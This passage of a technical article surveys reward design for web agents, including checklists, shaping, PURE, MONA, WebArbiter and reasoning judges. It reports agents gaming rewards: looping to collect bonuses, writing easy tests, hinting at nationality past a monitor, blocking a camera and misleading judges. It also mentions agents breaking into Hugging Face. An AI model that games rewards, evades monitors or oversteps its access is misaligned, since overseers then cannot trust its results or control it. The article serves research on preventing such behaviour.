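Kim and colleagues tested the model by having it rank an expert's action against four rejected ones. On WebArena tasks, the 8-billion-parameter version ranked the expert's action first at every step in 85% of runs, compared with 15% for GPT-4o given the same text and a checklist. That part of the test has only 69 steps, apparently from about 20 runs. On the larger part, which comes from the Mind2Web dataset of recorded demonstrations, the 8-billion-parameter version did so in between 51% and 61% of runs.

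A more practical test used 165 WebArena tasks, with five candidate actions at each step.

| Model that scores the candidates | Success rate, GPT-4o-mini agent | Success rate, GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.5% | 39.4% |

A weak prompted judge made the stronger agent worse. The trained model improved both agents and cost about a tenth as much as GPT-4o-mini. All the models in the table are old, so the differences between them matter more than their absolute scores.

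Web-Shepherd's most frequent errors are relevant to reward hacking because an agent trained on its scores could learn to avoid useful scrolling or to repeat actions. It sometimes gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information, and it sometimes missed the effect of an earlier action, which led the agent to repeat it. It also invented checklist items, such as using a filter on a site that had none. Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning with Web-Shepherd to future work, so whether an agent would learn these behaviors is unknown.

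A reward model that is good at selecting among actions an agent already proposes may not be good for training, which changes the actions the agent proposes. Liu and colleagues found that process reward models often beat outcome models at choosing among candidates, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where their noisier scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

### Getting paid to go in circles

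Suppose a developer gives the hotel agent 1.0 for a completed booking and, to encourage progress, 0.2 each time it reaches the checkout page. An agent that goes to checkout once and pays earns 1.2. An agent that leaves and returns to checkout until it has visited ten times earns 2.0 without booking anything. Each return trip takes two steps, so ten visits fit easily within the 30-step limit that Yang and colleagues used late in training. An agent that eventually books the hotel also earns more if it revisits checkout before paying.

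The problem is older than language models. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture on reward design, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly warns that step bonuses written by language models can favour longer runs and delayed endings.

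One fix is to reward each milestone only once. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) has a language model extract milestones from a phone agent's successful runs and update them when the agent finds a better route. A pointer marks the next milestone, and only an action that matches it earns the bonus, so returning to an earlier screen doesn't earn it again. In successful runs, the other steps get no milestone reward. The weight of the milestone rewards also shrinks over training, so the outcome reward makes up a growing share of the total.

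On AndroidWorld, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 32.8% of tasks before training, 36.2% after training with ordinary process rewards, 39.7% with outcome rewards and 44.0% with milestones. With a 3-billion-parameter agent, milestones again did best, at 31.0%, but process rewards did slightly better than outcome rewards, at 27.5% and 26.7%. Zheng and colleagues also emphasise the gains on hard tasks, where milestones reached 19.0%, process rewards 14.3% and outcome rewards 9.5%. These percentages imply that there were 21 hard tasks and that each method solved one more of them than the next best method.

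Agents can still exploit milestone rewards. The matching step compares a text description of the action with the text of the milestone and doesn't check the state of the app, so a failed action could earn the reward if its description sounds right. Milestones may also come from a failed run if the outcome judge wrongly approves it.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a more general way to stop the circling. The designer gives every state *s* a *potential* Φ(s), an estimate of how promising it is. Moving from *s* to *s′* then earns an extra reward of

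F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Progress earns a bonus, and moving back costs the same amount, apart from discounting.

Suppose the checkout page has a potential of 0.2 and every other state, including the end of the run, has a potential of 0. With γ = 1, the agent gains 0.2 when it reaches checkout and loses 0.2 when it leaves, whether it goes back or pays.

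| What the agent does | Total with 0.2 per visit | Total with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Visits checkout once and pays | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Visits ten times and never pays | 2.0 | 0 |
| Visits ten times and then pays | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The cancellation works for any potential and any route. When the extra rewards of a whole run are added up, with the usual discounting, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

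Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

The remainder depends only on the starting state *s₀*, which no action can change, so a policy that was best without the extra reward is still best with it. The potential at the end of a run must be zero, or the agent could gain reward by stopping in a state with a high potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who uses one has to rely on further facts about the task.

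In an example from Klassen's lecture, an agent must collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depends on how many it has collected. Similarly, a developer could reward a web agent for the change in its checklist score at each step, rather than for the score itself, and subtract any remaining score when the run ends.

In group-relative training, all runs in a group start from the same page, so with γ = 1 their extra rewards add up to the same constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. Shaping can therefore help only if the algorithm credits steps separately instead of using only each run's total. *TACO* (2026), a training method for agents that use tools, rewards the change in a potential between two points of a run. It estimates the potential at each point by probing what outcome reward the agent would get there. The paper presents the theorem as an argument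 for the design, not a guarantee, because GRPO's normalisation departs from the theorem's assumptions and the probe only approximates a state's value. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise says that such guarantees need extra conditions when rewards are normalised or critics are learned.

Potential-based shaping does not correct a wrong estimate of progress. Suppose the step judge gives the checkout page a potential of 0.9 when the agent has entered the wrong nights, because the page looks nearly finished. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the best policy stays the same even if the potential is wrong, and even if the designer changes it during training. This does not guarantee that a limited amount of training will reach that policy, and a bad potential can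 repeatedly send the agent to the wrong page while it learns. If the run hits its step limit there and the developer forgets to subtract the 0.9, the agent keeps nearly the value of a booking without having made one.

Shaping also does not fix the outcome reward. If the judge gives a reward of 1.0 for an invented confirmation number, inventing one is still the best policy after shaping.

### Scoring a run by its weakest step

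Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of the rewards that follow, so an agent can increase its reward by padding a run with extra steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called PURE, which replaces the sum with the minimum. Suppose an agent booking a hotel takes four steps that score 0.8, 0.7, −0.9 and 0.8, and the third step enters the wrong nights. The sum is 1.4, so the run looks good, and another harmless step would make it look better. Under PURE, the first three steps each receive −0.9 and the last receives 0, and extra steps can't raise the minimum. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight close to 1 for the lowest score and close to 0 for the rest, and leaves the remaining code unchanged.

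The experiments used mathematics problems and a process reward model trained on human labels for each step of a solution. With summed rewards, training collapsed at its 25th step. The reward model had scored passages of general thinking higher than attempts at a solution, so the language model learned to write such passages without solving the problems. By the 80th training step, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum reward instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 from training on checked final answers.

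Reward hacking still appeared at training step 270, when the model began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each step without access to later ones, and it gave these replies high scores. Taking the minimum of the step rewards doesn't prevent this, because a reply with almost no steps is very unlikely to contain a bad one. For a web agent, the equivalent would be stopping early.

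Cheng and colleagues prevented this by giving about 10% of the problems a reward for the correct final answer. The average score across the five benchmarks rose to 53.3. Most of that gain came from one contest, AMC23, which has only 40 questions, judging by its scores. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture of rewards beat training on final answers alone by about 0.6 points. Training also remained stable, which is stronger evidence for the mixture than the scores.

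The method may suit web agents less well than mathematics. An agent that enters the wrong dates, then notices and corrects them, has done the task, but its lowest-scoring step still determines the score for the run up to that point.

### Checks that can only subtract

*Lean4AgenticRL*, which trains agents for programming and command-line work, limits step rewards in another way. It divides a run into stages, such as finding a fault and testing a repair, and checks whether each stage met its goal. Code checks some of the goals and a language model judges the others. The outcome α and the stage result β are each 1 or −1, and a step in that stage receives

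α + 0.5β if the run succeeded, and α + 0.2β if it failed

A step in a successful run therefore gets 1.5 or 0.5, and a step in a failed run gets −0.8 or −1.2. Even if the stage judge rates a step in a failed run highly, that step gets a lower reward than any step in a successful run. The developers also use stage rewards only in groups where no run succeeded or at least 75% did, because outcome rewards give a less stable signal there.

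The developers then apply their fixed rules against repeated commands and other ritual behaviour. A step that breaks a rule receives −1 or less, and other steps receive nothing extra, so the agent can't earn reward from these rules.

*Lean4AgenticRL* reports that when the developers repeated a 30-step training run without these rules, the agent solved 49.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 56.0% with the rules. It also made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with the rules, and 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model. Training with the rules almost eliminated this repetition. The agent trained without them still beat the untrained model, which solved 44.0% of the tasks, so it had learned useful skills as well as the habit of repeating commands.

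The rules catch only the patterns on their list. When every run in a group fails, the stage judge's verdicts also determine which failures training encourages, so an exploit the list doesn't cover could become more common.

### Keeping the step checks separate

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, move the step checks into independent modules. Each module checks one item, such as a quotation or a calculation, against recorded evidence. Its score doesn't depend on the surrounding reasoning or on whether the final answer was right, so persuasive prose elsewhere in the run can't raise it. Together, the checks can add at most 1 to a run's process score, which limits the gain from repetition.

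Training uses only outcome rewards for the first 50 updates. After that, the reward is wE + (1 − w)P, where E is the outcome score, P is the process score and w is a random weight between 0 and 1, redrawn for each group of runs. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of evidence, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 60.18%, compared with 57.73% with ordinary GRPO.

With a random weight, the reward lacks the protection that *Lean4AgenticRL* builds in. A wrong answer that passes every check earns 1 − *w*, and a right answer that passes none earns *w*, so the wrong answer earns more whenever *w* is below 0.5. Xu and colleagues state that a passed check establishes only what that check tests. The hotel agent could book the wrong hotel in a run where every quoted price matches its screenshot.

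### MONA: no reward from later steps

Scoring each step doesn't stop an agent from planning for later rewards. The agent may take an odd step now because it will make a later judge more likely to give a high score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this multi-step reward hacking when the agent can get the high reward only by combining at least two steps. Ordinary process supervision allows it because the training algorithm still passes later rewards back to earlier steps.

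MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action *a* that maximises

reward for *a* + expected reward from all later steps

MONA replaces the second term:

reward for *a* + an overseer's approval of *a*

The overseer, a person or a model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task before seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans in which each step makes sense to the overseer.

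In the checkout loop, leaving the checkout page earns no reward itself but lets the agent collect 0.2 on its next visit. MONA doesn't credit that later reward to the decision to leave, so the agent has no reason to leave, and paying is the better action. Standard GRPO doesn't provide this protection because it assigns the whole run's advantage to every step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three small environments, using the same rewards for MONA and for ordinary reinforcement learning.

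| Environment | What ordinary training taught | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes tests for a program, then writes the program | Write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passes them | Lower training reward, better code on hidden tests |
| A model summarises a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary | Hint at nationality through the tone of the summary | About the best score possible without using nationality |
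| A simulated agent pushes one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with a box, then score twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |

In the loan task, the researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision, while cash flow was right only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the ordinary agent almost never triggered it. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application to expose the hidden hints. The ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't change. The two language model tasks had only two steps each, far fewer than a fifty-step web task.

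The approval for a step must not depend on what happens after it. In one variant, a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, and its result was used as the approval. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, because the frozen copy responded to the hints. This rules out scoring a step by continuing the run from there and checking the result, which is a common way to label steps cheaply. Web-Shepherd's training labels come from expert demonstrations, so its scores fit the requirement better.

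MONA can make an agent less capable, because the agent won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. If the overseer's approval reflected perfect foresight, MONA would find the best policy. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from that point, the agent does at least as well as that expert in theory. In the camera task, noisier approval forced the agent to look further ahead to do well, and looking further ahead made the exploit more likely.

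For these reasons, the paper advised against using MONA on then-current systems and recommended improving monitoring first. It gave this advice in January 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

MONA also does not prevent an exploit that fits into one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. An agent also still gains from making an action look better to the overseer than it is. If the overseer of the hotel task overlooks the wrong nights and approves the click on "pay", MONA still reinforces that click. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm by itself. The second condition is hard to meet for a payment, because it takes only one click.

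## Do verdicts reached by written reasoning resist exploitation?

Judges that reason in writing are harder to exploit, but they still aren't safe to train against. Judges that write an analysis before they rule are often more accurate than judges that give only a score or a choice. WebArbiter, one such judge for web agents, picked the right next action more often than the much larger general models it was compared with, but its developers haven't yet trained an agent on its verdicts. In the most direct experiment on training, models rewarded by reasoning judges learned to write answers that misled even a stronger judge without helping the user.

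### From scores to written judgments

A *generative* reward model, unlike a scalar one, writes its judgment as text and ends with a verdict. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier generative models often wrote text too superficial to improve the verdict. They trained *reasoning reward models*, which compare two replies to a user at length before choosing one.

RM-R1 first classifies the user's request. If the request involves mathematics, programming or similar reasoning, the model solves the problem itself and compares both replies with its own solution. For other requests, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies its choices and then judges both replies against it.

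The model first learns to reproduce about 8,700 judgments written by a stronger model, a step called *distillation*. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for choosing the reply that the training data marks as better.

The best version, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% on three tests of reward models, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar model, which has 70 billion parameters, and 77.7% for GPT-4o. The gain was largest where the judge could work out the answer itself. On the mathematics part of one test, the best version scored 91.8%, compared with 73% for the previous best model. Small models gained less, and the two 7-billion-parameter versions averaged 69.2% and 73.9%, below the 77.5% average of a scalar model with 8 billion parameters.

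All these tests compared written replies, not an agent's actions. In January 2026, *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* still described reasoning reward models for agents as under-explored.

### How WebArbiter compares two actions

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the RM-R1 approach to the individual steps of a web agent. Its model receives the user's instruction, the current page's address and an *accessibility tree*, a numbered text list of the page's visible elements. It also receives the agent's earlier actions and two candidate actions, each with the agent's stated reason.

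The model writes a summary of the current state, lists the criteria that matter at this step with a weight for each, compares the two actions against them, and names the better one. Zhang and colleagues call the criteria *principles*. The model derives them again at each step, whereas Web-Shepherd follows a checklist for the whole task.

Suppose the hotel agent has opened the right hotel's page, but the form shows the wrong dates. One candidate action clicks "Reserve" and the other opens the calendar. WebArbiter might give the most weight to the user's requirements, identify the dates as wrong, and choose the calendar. A checklist model might instead count the click on "Reserve" as progress towards booking a room.

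Zhang and colleagues give a similar case from GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent had to answer a message on a particular merge request, a proposal to change a project's code. The page listed several merge requests, and the agent hadn't yet established which one the user meant. Web-Shepherd favored opening one of them because this appeared to satisfy the checklist item about reviewing a merge request, while WebArbiter favored using the search box.

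### Rewarding the verdict but not the reasons

WebArbiter learned from about 30,000 pairs of a right and a wrong action, taken from Web-Shepherd's training collection. For 10,000 of the pairs, OpenAI's o3 wrote a justification that derived principles, applied them to the page and ended with a verdict. In the distillation stage, WebArbiter learned to reproduce these justifications. If *x* is the input and *j* is a justification of *L* tokens, this stage minimises

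−Σ log π(jₗ | x, j₁, …, jₗ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens from 1 to *L*. The remaining pairs served for reinforcement learning with GRPO. Here the judge itself is the policy. It writes seven justifications for each pair, and each one earns

R = +1 if the verdict matches the label, and −1 if it doesn't

The objective is to maximise

E[R] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[R] is the average reward, π_ref is the distilled model and β is 0.001. The KL penalty keeps the judge's writing close to what it learned from o3. RM-R1's objective has the same form and the same reward.

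This reward does not check the analysis. Suppose five of the seven justifications end with the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each of the five gets an advantage of about +0.63 and each of the other two about −1.58. If one of the five rests on a misreading of the page and reaches the right verdict by luck, training reinforces the misreading along with the verdict. Such luck is common because a guess between two actions is right half the time.

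*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measured how often judges choose the better of two replies but give a flawed critique. The rate was 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When models solved mathematics problems, correct answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare, because a bad argument seldom leads to the right number. The rates for judges may be somewhat too high because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each critique by its similarity to a human one, so a sound reason that the person hadn't mentioned could count as a flaw.

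One remedy is to reward the reasons as well. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies two scores:

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

The outcome score is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. The rationale score depends on how many of the human reviewers' reasons appear in the judge's list and how near the top they are. A right verdict with none of the reviewers' reasons earns nothing. Using this method for web agents would require people to write reasons for thousands of comparisons between actions.

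WebArbiter's stated weights aren't a strict calculation either. In two of the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, they add up to 90% and 110%. A developer can check the justification for mistakes but can't assume it fully explains the verdict.

### Results on WebPRMBench

Zhang and colleagues also released WebPRMBench, a test of judges that score single steps. It contains 1,150 states, each with one right action and four wrong ones. The right actions come from successful AgentRewardBench runs, which annotators checked and edited to remove any detours. Various language models proposed the wrong actions.

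*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of single comparisons that the judge gets right. *Best-of-N accuracy* is the share of states in which the judge prefers the right action to all four wrong ones. Guessing at random on each comparison would give a pairwise accuracy of 50% and a best-of-N accuracy of about 6%. The table gives best-of-N accuracy.

| Judge | Mind2Web (707 states) | WebArena (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) | Average |
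|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArbiter-7B | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.9% | 64.1% | 61.3% | 60.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 55.2% | 60.3% |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.9% | 42.8% |

AssistantBench has open-ended tasks on real websites, and WorkArena has office tasks on business software. WebArbiter leads GPT-5 by 9.1 points overall, but most of that lead comes from Mind2Web, which also supplied WebArbiter's training data. On the other three sets, WebArbiter averages 69.6% and GPT-5 66.5%. Part of that gap comes from AssistantBench, where WebArbiter was right on only two more states than GPT-5 (21 versus 19). If all the states in the three sets count equally, the lead is about two points, which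 could be chance. Still, matching GPT-5 on unfamiliar sites is notable for a model with 7 billion parameters.

The general models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025. In *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on the three unfamiliar sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 65.9% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.7%, so WebArbiter's advantage had nearly disappeared. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

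### What the reasoning contributes

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the training to see which ones mattered. Separating Mind2Web from the datasets the judge didn't train on shows the difference most clearly. All figures are best-of-N accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model.

| Training | Mind2Web | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| Right answers only, no written reasoning | 60.9% | 54.1% |
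| Reinforcement learning only | 86.0% | 35.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a prompt to state principles | 88.0% | 49.0% |
| Distillation without principles, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 42.1% |
| Distillation with principles, 10,000 pairs | 63.4% | 59.2% |
| Full WebArbiter training | 89.5% | 69.6% |

Reinforcement learning alone more than doubled accuracy on Mind2Web, but it lowered accuracy on WebArena and AssistantBench and barely changed it on WorkArena. The judge had evidently learned shortcuts, relying on features that predict the right action in its training data but not on other sites. Written reasoning didn't prevent this. The version distilled without principles scored highest on Mind2Web but slightly worse than the untrained model elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues conclude that without principles, the model tends to invent a plausible reason for an action after the fact.

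In the comparison on 10,000 pairs, a model that learned o3's justifications averaged 60.3% across all four sets, while a model that learned only the right answers from the same amount of data averaged 54.0%. But o3 was much more capable than the model it taught, so some of the gain may come from o3's knowledge of websites rather than from reasoning in writing.

A different method achieved almost the same accuracy without asking the judge to reason. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), a second model predicts what page each candidate action would lead to, and the judge receives these predictions with the actions. The judge, again Qwen2.5-7B, learned only to name the better action. Its average best-of-N accuracy was 55.8% without the predictions and 72.7% with them, compared with 74.6% for WebArbiter. Part of the benefit of written reasoning may therefore be that it makes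 the judge consider what an action will do.

### Choosing actions for a working agent

In the next test, an agent proposed five actions at each step, and WebArbiter chose one through a knockout tournament of four comparisons. The tasks came from WebArena-Lite, as in the Web-Shepherd tests. The success rates below are averages over five sites.

| Judge that chooses the action | GPT-4o-mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
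|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 34.3% | 40.7% |
| WebArbiter-7B | 40.5% | 47.0% |

The agents and most of the judges here are old. The comparison is also not fully direct, because Zhang and colleagues copied the results for Web-Shepherd and for the agents without a judge from the Web-Shepherd paper. The percentages imply that those results cover 165 tasks and the new ones only 155. If WebArbiter had failed all ten missing tasks, its success rate over 165 tasks would be 38.2% with the weaker agent and 43.6% with the stronger one. Web-Shepherd's rates over 165 tasks are 34.5% and 39.4%, so WebArbiter would still lead, but only by about four points.

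Differences in the software around the agent can matter more than that. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* reports that GPT-4o without a judge succeeded on only 13.9% of WebArena-Lite tasks. In the same set-up, letting GPT-4o choose among five of its own proposals raised success to 21.8%, and showing it the predicted pages raised success to 28.5%.

Peng and colleagues trained a newer 9-billion-parameter model on 10,000 WebArbiter examples, without the reinforcement learning stage. With its guidance, the two agents reached 32.9% and 38.2%, slightly below Web-Shepherd's results. Distillation may not be enough to beat a checklist in practice, although this comparison also combines results from different set-ups.

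### Do these tests measure robustness?

Zhang and colleagues describe WebArbiter's judgments as robust to changes in websites and resistant to misleading cues. The results on unfamiliar sites support the first claim but provide much less evidence about whether an agent could exploit the judge.

WebPRMBench leaves out many of the wrong actions that are hardest to judge. A language model's alternative to the right action is often another valid route, and counting it as wrong would penalise good judges. The benchmark therefore includes only wrong actions that were clearly invalid or made no progress. This excludes many near misses, which an agent in training would have an incentive to produce.

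The benchmark also doesn't label any action as irreversible. A judge loses as many points for wrongly preferring a useless scroll as for wrongly preferring a payment, so it can score high and still make frequent errors on the few actions that matter most.

WebArbiter's training data has a related weakness. Peng and colleagues found that only 24% of its pairs contrasted two actions of the same type on elements that were on the page. In most of the others, the wrong action either referred to an element that didn't exist or was a different type of action from the correct one, such as typing instead of clicking. A judge can learn to reject such actions without understanding the task. Peng and colleagues also checked 100 of the actions labeled wrong by hand and found that 30 were valid.

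They built a replacement by altering steps from successful runs. For example, where the right action selects 28 January in an airline's calendar, the wrong one selects 25 February. Other wrong actions repeat an earlier step or submit a search before the agent has typed anything. This raised the share of close contrasts to 75%, and the number of valid actions among 100 checked fell to 12. With about 10,000 pairs from each source, the new data gave better average results for all six base models. For the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, best-of-N accuracy rose from 43.5% to 51.3%.

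Choosing among five actions is also a weak test of the judge, because a flaw can affect the result only if one of the five proposals triggers it. Training can make such proposals more common.

### Two mistakes that an agent could learn to use

Zhang and colleagues describe two of WebArbiter's recurring failures, both from GitLab. In the first, the user wanted to see their to-do list. One candidate action clicked the link to the list, and the other only moved the pointer over it. WebArbiter gave the largest weight, 40%, to correctness and safety. It preferred hovering because this might reveal more information without leaving the page, but hovering did nothing.

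The accessibility tree doesn't show what happens when the pointer rests on an element, so the model's verdict was partly a guess. Caution was also unnecessary, since opening a to-do list is harmless. An agent trained on such verdicts might learn to hover over links instead of following them, which would earn approval at each step but never finish the task.

In the second failure, the user wanted to set their status to "Enjoying life". One candidate said it would use the "Set status" option, but its action clicked element 6780 instead of the real "Set status" button, element 6678. The better candidate opened the profile settings. WebArbiter's principles included checking that the action referred to the correct element, but it judged both references correct and chose the first candidate. Its input included the page's list of elements, so it could have found the error.

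So a judge can name the right check and report that the action passed without doing the check. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the close match between the candidate's stated reason and the user's request. If this judge supplied the reward, an agent could score higher by writing better reasons for the same actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) finds more generally that an agent's account of its reasoning and progress can sway the judges evaluating it.

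Some of this is avoidable. Peng and colleagues don't show their judge the candidates' stated reasons, and the Universal Verifier gives screenshots precedence over the agent's claims. A simple program could also look up the element by its number and show the judge its real label. Sampling up to 32 evaluations raised WebArbiter's accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but it would do little to correct a consistent error such as the preference for hovering.

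### What happens when a policy trains against a reasoning judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment missing for WebArbiter, though with general writing tasks instead of websites. As in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work on overoptimisation, they used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human judgment. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some judges reasoned in writing before scoring, and others gave only a score. The researchers then used the judges' scores to train three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

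Every model trained with a judge that gave only a score ended up reward hacking. The training judge's scores approached the maximum while the stand-in's scores fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the stand-in's scores also kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. This would count as success by the usual test for overoptimisation, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to mislead the stand-in as well, and that the high-scoring answers didn't do what the user had asked. One model, based on Llama 3.1, did this consistently in the roughly 100 outputs they inspected.

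The same model also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, scoring 89.6% on creative writing compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The models based on Qwen didn't reach the same level, so the size of the effect depends on the starting model. Liu and colleagues rewrote the stand-in's instructions several times to include warnings about the misleading answers, but it still failed to detect them.

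A judge's agreement with the stand-in before training did little to predict the outcome. The table compares several judges from the experiment. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the stand-in | Result of training on its scores |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14 billion parameters, with rubrics from the stand-in | 89.7 | The stand-in's score fell |
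| Reasoning, 8 billion, no distillation | 86.0 | The stand-in's score fell |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, about 43 tokens per verdict | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, about 200 tokens per verdict | 86.0 | Better, but below the longest reasoning |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, about 980 tokens per verdict | 89.3 | The stand-in's score kept rising, through misleading answers |

The first and last judges were almost equally accurate, but training on them had different results. Longer reasoning evidently made the judge harder to satisfy with crude tricks. Distillation also mattered, and may explain the final result. A judge that learns its reasoning from a stronger model may also learn that model's blind spots, so that an answer that misleads the judge also misleads the stronger model. Models trained on the undistilled judges misled only those judges. If this explanation is right,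 o3 would be a poor independent check on an agent trained with WebArbiter, because WebArbiter learned its reasoning from o3.

This experiment had no objective measure of quality, so its conclusion depends on the researchers' reading of the outputs. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. The judges received the problem and a solution and answered only yes or no, without written reasoning, so the results show what happens when the proposed defence is absent.

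After 150 training steps, a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 91% of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's answers, up from 57%, but the policy's true accuracy had fallen from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%. A 1-billion-parameter judge came to accept almost every answer while accuracy dropped to 2%. Stronger judges limited the damage, but none clearly improved accuracy. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained about 5 points, so a model of that size could learn the task. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no reliable gain even then.

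Many of the wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like good work. In one, every step was right until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A judge that did the sum itself, as RM-R1 does, would probably have caught this. Written reasoning probably helps most with errors like this, where the judge can work out the answer from what it has been given. A web judge often can't, because the evidence is in a database or on a page it hasn't seen.

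Training on an elaborate judge can still improve real performance. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds a critic from several cooperating language models to assess the runs of agents that use graphical interfaces. Using the critic as the reward in online reinforcement learning improved results on AndroidWorld by 10.3%, and using it to select runs for further training improved them by 6.9%. AndroidWorld checks the phone's state with programs, so the agent couldn't have achieved these gains by persuading a judge. The gains are consistent with Yang and colleagues' results on live websites. Neither result rules out later exploitation, because the misleading answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment took hold only after several hundred steps.

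### Turning comparisons into a reward

WebArbiter would need some adaptation before it could train an agent, because it compares two actions and GRPO needs a score for each. Liu and colleagues solved this problem for a judge that compares written replies. The reward for each reply is the share of its comparisons that it wins against the other replies in the group:

rᵢ = (number of wins) / (G − 1)

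where *G* is the size of the group. Eight candidates require 28 comparisons, and in their experiments this kind of training took about six times as long as training with single scores. The outcome was the same as before. The judge that reasoned in writing was more accurate than the one that didn't (94.8% against 90.0%), and it too produced a model that scored very well by misleading other judges.

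Another drawback of a reward based on wins is that the average reward in a group is always one half, however bad the candidates are. If all eight proposed actions would book the wrong nights, some still win more comparisons than others, and training reinforces those. When each action comes with a stated reason, the winner may just be the action with the most convincing reason. The knockout tournament has the same limitation, because WebArbiter must answer "Response 1" or "Response 2" and can't reject both.

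Zhang and colleagues call training an agent on WebArbiter's verdicts an important open direction. A useful test would run for many hundreds of steps and measure success with programs that read the website's records, since another language model might make the same mistakes as WebArbiter.

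## What does irreversibility add to the risk?

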